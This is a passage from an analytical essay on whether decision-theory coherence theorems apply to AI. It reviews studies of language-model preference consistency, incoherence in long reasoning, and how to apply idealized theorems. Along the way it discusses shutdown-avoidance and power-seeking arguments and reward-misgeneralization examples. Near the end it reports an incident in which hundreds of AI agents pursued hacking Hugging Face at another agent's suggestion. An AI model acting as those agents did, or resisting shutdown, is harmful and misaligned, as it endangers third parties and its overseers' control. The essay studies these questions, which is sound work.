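A small increase in the money offered could distinguish indifference from a gap in preferences. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should prefer $3,100 to the car. If it had a gap, it might still answer "A" whichever option was listed first at $3,100, and perhaps at $3,500.

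The test needs a control, because a model might favor whichever option is labeled "A". Suppose it reliably takes $3,100 over $3,000, whichever is listed first. Then its bias towards "A" is worth less than $100, and can determine its choice between the car and the money only when the money is within $100 of the car's value. That range spans less than $200, so the bias can't explain why the model answers "A" in both orders at both $3,000 and $3,500. The question would also have to specify the car, since otherwise the model might imagine different cars on different occasions.

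A measure called "completeness" may not test the completeness axiom. Mazeika and colleagues call their confidence score a proxy for completeness, but an agent that is exactly indifferent between every pair of options satisfies the axiom and would get the lowest possible score. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines completeness as the probability that the model's answer is one of the options on offer, so a model that tossed a coin between tea and coffee would get a perfect score.

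### Improving an option step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran the closest existing test to this one in *Incoherent Values?*. They took statements from the same collection and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. A statement about a recession, for instance, could range from a deep slump to a mild one. After discarding unclear cases, they had 100 sets of seven. They compared each version with 30 fixed statements from outside its set, 20 times each, in 16 setups that covered several models with and without step-by-step reasoning.

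As a statement improves, a consistent model should choose it at least as often over the same alternative. On average, only 59.5% of the ladders (series of increasingly better versions of a statement) passed this test at every step. Yet when models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. So a model may prefer version five to version four, and version four to some outside statement, but prefer the outside statement to version five. A preferential gap alone can't explain this cycle.

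The rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering* was much lower, probably in part because its triples were drawn at random from a list with items as different as a kayak and an asteroid strike, so most were easy to rank. The ladder test is also strict, since one dip in six steps counts as a failure. If dips were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean a dip at about 8% of steps.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
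|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning affected consistency more than size did, and the middle-sized model did best. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that consistency doesn't simply emerge with scale. They add that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

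A high score can be misleading because a flat line also passes. A model that always chose the outside statement, however good the alternative became, would never show a dip. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate but the smallest share of ladders with a clear upward trend, at 58%.

Random choice could also make an agent with a gap look inconsistent. If it tossed a fair coin for each of the 20 trials at two neighboring steps, the better version would win fewer trials than the worse one in about 44% of cases. But Ajayi and colleagues found that models usually chose almost entirely one way or the other, so random choice can't explain most of the failures.

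*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and also found that models that reasoned before answering complied more often. The one it studied most closely, a small version of Qwen3, came close to maximizing expected money. But when told to feel even mild fear, the model never gambled. It also strongly preferred a bet with known even odds to one with unknown odds. That could violate Savage's theory, though a single such choice could also come from a belief that the unknown odds are worse than even.

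### One utility function or several

Some of a model's inconsistency may come from its using several rankings, each consistent on its own. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven models on four tasks and found that a mixture of rankings often explained the inconsistencies better than a single utility function with random errors. For example, if a model followed the ranking of one of Drexler's three programs, chosen at random each time, its most frequent answers would form the same cycle as the programs' majority vote.

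A mixture of utility functions resembles the set of utility functions that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok use to describe incomplete preferences, but a model following a mixture may have a definite preference on each occasion, which changes from one occasion to the next. By Thornley's behavioral definition, such a model would still lack a preference. Counting a model's answers is not enough to tell whether incomplete preferences or changing ones describe it better.

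Models can also be inconsistent when asked for amounts of money. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a traveler or tenant and asked what that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model answers $300 for one flight and $400 for another. If both tickets cost the same, the better flight's price would have to rise by $100 to make the person indifferent between them. If the model answers $40 when asked directly for this increase, no single set of dollar values fits its answers. The researchers found large inconsistencies of this kind, and repeating the questions did not remove them.

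These answers are a model's guesses about someone else, so they reveal little about any goals of its own. The test also assumes that an offer's utility is the item's value minus its price, which isn't one of the four axioms. But the test matters for software that uses such answers to shop for a person.

Even a perfectly consistent set of answers might have no influence on what a model does. *Do LLMs have desires* points out that people show what they value by working harder for it, but a model choosing between two statements has no chance to do this. The post proposes telling a model that an outcome will come about if it does a task well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compares the work that models produced for outcomes they ranked high and low. In 8,400 blind comparisons, the preferred outcomes did not lead to better work. This shows that a utility function can fit a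 model's answers well without predicting its effort. It doesn't prove that the model has no goals, because the model may have doubted that the outcomes were real or may already have been doing its best.

### Bias, variance and long reasoning

In 2026 Sohl-Dickstein and others tested his theory on AI models directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into a part that is the same every time and a part that varies:

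Error = Bias² + Variance

Incoherence = Variance ÷ Error

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a mean squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same error, but its average answer is right, so all of the error comes from variance and its incoherence is 1. A model that answers 8 and 14 equally often has an average answer of 11, so its squared bias is 1, its variance is 9 and its incoherence is 0.9.

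The researchers applied versions of this measure to science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 answers per question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also appeared among answers to the same question, where the longer half showed more incoherence and about the same accuracy.

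Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

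These findings are compatible with the evidence that reasoning makes choices more consistent. Ajayi and colleagues switched reasoning on and off, while the strongest effect in *The Hot Mess of AI* comes from natural differences in how long models reason. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced incoherence, but an agent can't average an email it has already sent with other attempts.

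Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that their measure of incoherence can't support this because it is a ratio, the share of a model's error due to variance. If squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, although both kinds of error have shrunk. The critique also notes that a rock would count as perfectly coherent, since its behavior doesn't vary.

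The measure also doesn't test any of the four axioms. It requires a known right answer, and it captures variation in answers rather than in goals. An agent that wanted to sabotage a program could insert a different bug each time, which would appear as variance even though its goal never changed. Hägele and colleagues say their tasks probably gave models the right objective, and they worry that bias would dominate if training rewarded the wrong one. Their results are good evidence that long tasks produce erratic mistakes, but much weaker evidence about what a capable model would do if it had learned a harmful goal.

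### Axioms as checks and training penalties

Most of these studies check models for a few signs of consistency and count the failures. Andrews proposes using representation theorems to find every contradiction in a set of answers. If the answers satisfy such a theorem's conditions, some utility function or set of probabilities fits them, and no further test of the same data can find an inconsistency of that kind. Developers could therefore check a model's consistency without knowing the right answers.

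For probabilities, Andrews measures the most that a bookmaker could be sure of winning per dollar of the tickets' face value. Someone who pays 60 cents for a $1 ticket on rain and 60 cents for a $1 ticket against it is sure to lose 20 cents on the two, so the penalty is 0.10. If the two prices added up to a dollar, the penalty would be zero. For choices between goods, he uses the budget index, and for choices under uncertainty, he uses a similar score that tests beliefs and preferences together. Developers could report these scores or train a model to reduce them. Andrews presents this as a proposal, without experiments, and says that nobody appears to have run the joint test on a language model.

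The theorems he uses apply to finite sets of choices, and he notes that continuity conditions place no restriction on a finite list of options. A model that refuses a one-in-a-million chance of disaster may still accept a one-in-a-billion chance. There are always smaller odds than those tested, so no finite test can show that a model would refuse every risk.

Andrews warns that a model could pass every check and still have terrible goals. Developers also have to decide which axioms they want a model to satisfy. For example, a penalty based on expected utility would punish a dislike of unknown odds, which some people may consider sensible caution.

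He also cites evidence on whether training removes inconsistency without penalizing it directly. Researchers used reinforcement learning to make a model forecast real events more accurately, and its forecasts also became harder to exploit, though they hadn't trained it for that. This supports Yudkowsky's argument that rewarding good results also removes waste. But training for accuracy creates no similar pressure to rank the egg and the album, because no later event can show which was the right choice, as it can for a forecast.

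A penalty on inconsistent choices could supply that reason. The shop manager whose weights shift from day to day would sometimes contradict her earlier choices, which would worsen her score on the budget index. A model trained with such a penalty might settle on one fixed weighting and lose its preferential gap. Developers who wanted to keep gaps, as Thornley proposes for shutdown, would have to exclude choices that involve those gaps from the penalty.

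## What good practice in applying a theorem to AI looks like

No real machine meets the conditions of these theorems exactly. Even the most consistent language models sometimes contradict themselves. But a false assumption isn't always a problem. Astronomers can treat the Earth as a single point when they calculate its path around the Sun and still get the right answer. Philosophers of science and economists have developed several tests for whether an idealization is harmless, and these also work for arguments about AI.

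### Removing one simplification at a time

In 1985 the philosopher Ernan McMullin illustrated one test with Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. Bohr ignored relativity, although the electron in his model moves at almost 1% of the speed of light. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity to the model. The energies he calculated were close to Bohr's, and they also accounted for fine detail in hydrogen's spectrum that Bohr's model had missed. The two models agree for slow electrons, so Bohr's main results didn't depend on ignoring relativity.

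Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that scientists can check a model against a somewhat more realistic one and trust the first within the range where the two agree. The second model can have idealizations of its own. Sommerfeld's, for example, still treated the proton as having no parts. This standard is weaker than the one some philosophers read in McMullin, which is that scientists must eventually put back everything they left out. No model would ever be justified by that stricter standard, because nobody has a complete description of any real system.

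This weaker standard suits AI, since nobody can fully describe how a large neural network works. Critch's result about cooperating programs meets it on one point, because the result still holds when the length of proofs is limited, if the limit is high enough. A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which Levine describes, concerns what an agent's choices reveal about its model of the world. It goes further than Critch's result by measuring how much an idealization matters.

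Suppose an agent must choose between treatment A, which works only on type-A patients, and treatment B, which works only on type-B patients, without knowing the patient's type. Researchers vary the share of type-A patients and tell the agent what it is. If the agent switches from B to A when the share passes 40%, it acts as if 0.4 times A's success rate equals 0.6 times B's, so it must regard A as 1.5 times as effective. A slightly careless agent might switch at 42%, and researchers would infer a ratio of about 1.4.

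Richens and Everitt extend this method to whole networks of causes. A perfect agent's choices reveal its causal model exactly. If the choices fall slightly short of the best possible, the error in the recovered model is at most roughly proportional to the shortfall. The theorem has other conditions, such as researchers knowing the agent's utility function, but this bound shows readers how much the assumption of perfect choice matters.

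Luo and Chua cite a rule from the philosopher John Earman that an effect isn't genuine if it disappears when we remove the idealizations. The conclusion that an AI will act on a single utility function depends on one such idealization, the completeness axiom. Without that axiom, the single function is replaced by a set of functions that may disagree. By Earman's rule, then, we shouldn't predict a single utility function for agents that may have preferential gaps.

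### Reaching the same conclusion from different assumptions

Another test is to derive a conclusion several times from different assumptions. The biologist Richard Levins wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and Harris notes that philosophers still argue about this line. In *Economics as robustness analysis*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2007) defend the practice, which they say makes up much of theoretical economics. They argue that showing an assumption to be false is no objection to a conclusion that doesn't depend on it.

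Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that deriving a result again produces no new evidence about the world. Michael Weisberg replied in *Robustness Analysis* that doing so can still confirm a theorem to some degree. Other critics doubted that the models in one field are ever independent enough, since they tend to share assumptions. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* proposes a compromise in which each new derivation can raise our confidence a little, but high confidence requires showing that the conclusion doesn't depend on any of the false assumptions.

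Turner and Tadepalli dropped the power-seeking theorems' assumption that agents are optimal and still found that most settings favor keeping options open. But the conclusion about shutdown can reverse if the modeler lists shutdown as five states instead of one. Tarsney's first two results don't depend on counting states, so they give a firmer basis for predictions where they apply.

The theorems that lead to expected utility likewise share the assumption of completeness, so their agreement doesn't support it.

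### Theory when criticized, policy when not

Even a well-understood model can do harm if people forget its assumptions. *Chameleons* (Pfleiderer, 2020) describes how this happens in finance. An economist, Q, proves that X follows from certain assumptions. Others write that "Q shows that X", and soon some of them treat X as a plausible claim about the real economy. If a critic questions the assumptions, its defenders answer that all models are unrealistic, or that X should be taken seriously until someone disproves it. Pfleiderer calls such a model a chameleon because its supporters present it as a guide to policy until someone criticizes it, and then as mere theory.

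Pfleiderer doesn't object to exploring strange assumptions. He calls the results "bookshelf models" and asks people to check the assumptions against what they already know before using one. For example, a government shouldn't design an auction of radio frequencies using a model in which all the bidders are identical. He also warns that a skilled theorist can choose assumptions to produce a wide range of results, so the existence of a model that supports a claim is weak evidence for it. Thorstad uses his Dreamland example to show how easily this can be done with AI. By changing only the list of states, he used a theorem about avoiding shutdown to argue that AI would choose to count sheep forever.

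Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, reply that economists should test doubtful models rigorously instead of rejecting them in advance. Pfleiderer thinks Hatcher and Minford expect too much of the available data, since economists can rarely run the experiments they would need. AI researchers, by contrast, can run thousands of experiments on current AI systems, but they can't test a machine that doesn't exist yet. Any claim about such a machine therefore needs Pfleiderer's check on its assumptions, even a reassuring one, such as the claim that a robot that is unsure what people want will let them switch it off.

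### Standards for agents that fall short

Unlike the assumptions of physics, the axioms of decision theory can also serve as advice. The philosopher Mark Colyvan argued in 2013 that many supposed norms of rationality are idealizations adopted for convenience, much as physicists assume a fluid can't be compressed. On his view, someone who breaks an axiom isn't necessarily making a mistake, because the axiom may only simplify the mathematics.

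In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), the philosopher Julia Staffel argues that agents gain by getting closer to an ideal they can't reach, as long as they approach it in the right way. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 60% and also gives no rain a probability of 60%. One common measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared errors, which here come to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Lowering both probabilities to 50% removes the inconsistency and reduces the total to 0.50. Changing them to 95% for rain and 5% for no rain also removes it, but the total rises to about 1.8 if the day is dry.

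Both changes make the person perfectly consistent, but only the first is sure to make them more accurate. Similarly, we can know that training will make an AI more consistent without knowing whether it will improve in other ways.

### A procedure

People in the AI debate have proposed their own rules for using theorems. Combined with the tests from philosophy and economics, these rules form a seven-step procedure.

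1. State every condition, including any that the definitions contain. Thornley pointed out in 2023 that this can take just a few extra words. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, lists all four axioms and adds that the argument doesn't apply to agents with incomplete preferences.
2. Check that the theorem's conclusion is the claim the argument needs. Thorstad notes that "power" in the theorem by Turner and colleagues means being well placed to achieve one's goals. An AI that wanted to save the whales would seek power in this sense too.
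3. Ask whether the AI will meet each condition, rather than whether it would be irrational not to. Bales and Thornley both make this distinction.
4. Replace doubtful conditions with more realistic ones and see which conclusions survive.
5. Ask what training adds. Bales suggests that an AI may come close to maximizing expected utility mainly in situations like those it was trained on. Thorstad wants arguments about power-seeking to include assumptions about how a system learns and how its developers build it.
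6. If the conclusion doesn't strictly follow, claim only that it has become more likely, as Bales does about expected utility.
7. Compare several models. Bales would include a theory of the brain as a predictor, and calls such models "small islands of evidence in a vast sea of uncertainty".

The last step helps only if the models differ in the assumption that is in doubt.

### One passage, step by step

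In September 2026, Levine published an invitation to mathematicians to work on AI safety. In it, he asks why we should expect AI agents to maximize expected utility. He says one answer comes from "coherence theorems", of which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is the classical example. He gives two reasons why real agents might fit the theorem. An agent with intransitive preferences will pay to trade in a circle, so competition may gradually favor agents that look like maximizers. Developers also train agents with a numerical reward, which gives the agents an explicit objective. But he warns that the theory's assumption of unlimited computation is a serious drawback.

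The passage does the first step well. Levine states all four axioms, says that the list of outcomes is finite, and concludes only that an agent satisfying the axioms behaves "as if" it maximized expected utility. Many earlier summaries left out some or all of this.

On the second step, the phrase "coherence theorem" can mislead readers. In the dispute between Thornley and Yudkowsky, it meant a theorem about agents that avoid dominated strategies. Levine uses it for any theorem that derives utility maximization from axioms about preferences, including the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which isn't about losses. He is correct on that definition, but readers who know the other meaning could think the theorem itself shows that inconsistent agents lose out.

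The theorem also allows descriptions of outcomes that Levine's argument about competition cannot use. Levine suggests that an outcome could be a whole trajectory, meaning everything that happens from the agent's first step to its last. Trading in a circle and standing still would then be different outcomes, and an agent may prefer the circle, as with the apple, the banana and the carrot. For his argument about competition, Levine has to call the circle a waste, and that requires a shorter list of outcomes, on which the agent finishes with the same thing it had at the start.

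The largest omission is at the third step. Competitive pressure against trading in circles is a reason to expect fewer cycles, but not to expect an AI to compare every pair of options, satisfy independence, or accept a small enough risk of any outcome. It doesn't fully support transitivity either, since the driver who couldn't compare Berkeley with Palo Alto had intransitive preferences without a cycle.

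Levine's other reason, training by reward, could cover all four axioms, because an agent that cared only about its expected reward would satisfy them all. But he says in a footnote that trained agents often don't adopt the reward as their goal, and he adds that a theory predicting an agent's goals from its training would be an important advance. This is a good answer to the fifth step, since it identifies what nobody yet knows. Without such a theory, though, the passage gives little reason to expect completeness or continuity.

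For the fourth and seventh steps, Levine supplies a second model, which comes from neuroscience and needs less computation. Its agent has a "goal distribution", a set of probabilities for the observations it would like to receive, and it acts to make its observations unsurprising by that standard. A creature whose distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. The agent also values information for its own sake. Its score for a plan is

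expected surprise − expected information,

and it picks a plan with a low score.

The second model shares some of the first model's assumptions. Levine points out that without the information term, it reduces to expected utility with a particular kind of utility function. With the term, it can violate the independence axiom. For example, an agent that likes two rooms equally would rather enter one chosen at random than either one for certain, because on entering it would learn which room it was in. An expected utility maximizer would be indifferent. But the second model still gives every plan a single score, so its agent can always compare two plans. Using both models therefore tests independence and the assumption of unlimited computation, but not completeness.

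The sixth step needs little correction, since Levine writes only that competition "may" favor such agents. A version of his argument that followed the whole procedure could still be short:

An agent acts as if it maximized expected utility if it can compare all lotteries over a fixed list of outcomes and its preferences are transitive, continuous and independent. Competition and training probably make an AI less likely to waste what its developers measure, which brings it closer to meeting these conditions. They are weaker reasons to expect it to compare every pair of options or to accept a small risk of any outcome.

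The missing conditions matter more in Levine's invitation than they would in a textbook, because he is trying to influence what mathematicians work on. The open problem in this part of his survey concerns an agent with a known utility function. A mathematician who noticed the assumption of completeness might instead ask what can be learned from the choices of an agent with several utility functions.

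### What a computer-checked proof adds

Mathematicians increasingly write proofs in languages such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. This removes nearly all doubt about whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions. It also helps with the first step of the procedure, because the computer rejects a proof that relies on an unstated assumption.

But an author can put an assumption in a definition. If a Lean file defines a preference as a ranking of all the options, completeness won't appear among the theorem's listed conditions, as happened with Shah's small theorem. Levine describes a related failure in an imaginary tool for proving inequalities, which produces a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician wanted. The computer can't check the statement against what the mathematician intended.

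A proof can show that a theorem is true, but not whether a real AI meets its conditions. Levine separates these two questions well in an example about networks that learn arithmetic. Researchers trained a small network to add numbers as on a clock, where 8 + 7 = 3 if there are twelve hours. They examined its weights and found that it had learned to do this with waves of different frequencies. A theorem guarantees that this method gives the right answers, but the researchers had to look at the network to find out that it used the method. In related networks, the details vary from one training run to the next.

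The gap between a theorem and the system it is applied to is much smaller when the theorem is about a program that people wrote. Duclaux and colleagues used Lean to check what happens when certain programs with limited proof searches play against each other. Those results apply to any correctly running copy of the programs. To apply them to two language models, someone would first have to show, by some means other than Lean, that the models reason about each other the way the programs do.

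### When the conditions get in the way

Following the procedure can make a paper hard to read. Clark's main idea is simple. An AI that is sure of its goal, and sure that it is pursuing the goal well, has something to lose if people can overrule it. But Clark's thesis attaches so many conditions to this idea that many readers will have to reread it to find the claim. The paper then lists further assumptions about how to measure success, some of which affect only its later calculations. This precision helps specialists see exactly why the argument doesn't apply to Thornley's proposal, but other readers might give up before they reach a claim they would have accepted if it had been stated plainly.

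The economist Dani Rodrik made a similar complaint in an interview with Prospect, saying that economists feel they have to turn fairly simple arguments into mathematics even when words would do. Bostrom's argument that an agent with a long-term goal has a reason to survive can be made in words, because it works even for an agent that can't rank all its options.

Refuting a theorem-based argument does not refute the fears that people used it to support. Thorstad therefore examines a separate argument about misalignment, based on how training goes wrong. In one of his examples, a system rewarded when it saw few dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad doubts that such failures in very simple systems show that a far more capable AI would disregard human welfare enough to disempower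 humanity.

Levine mentions a case with more capable systems. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the AI company Hugging Face's site after another AI agent, not a human, suggested it. The incident is direct evidence, independent of the four axioms, that AI can pursue a harmful goal no human gave it, though it doesn't show that the agents wanted power.

A writer can find out how much an argument depends on a theorem by deleting the theorem and rereading the argument. If the argument is just as convincing, the theorem and its conditions can stay out. If it is weaker, readers need to know the conditions, because part of the argument depends on them.
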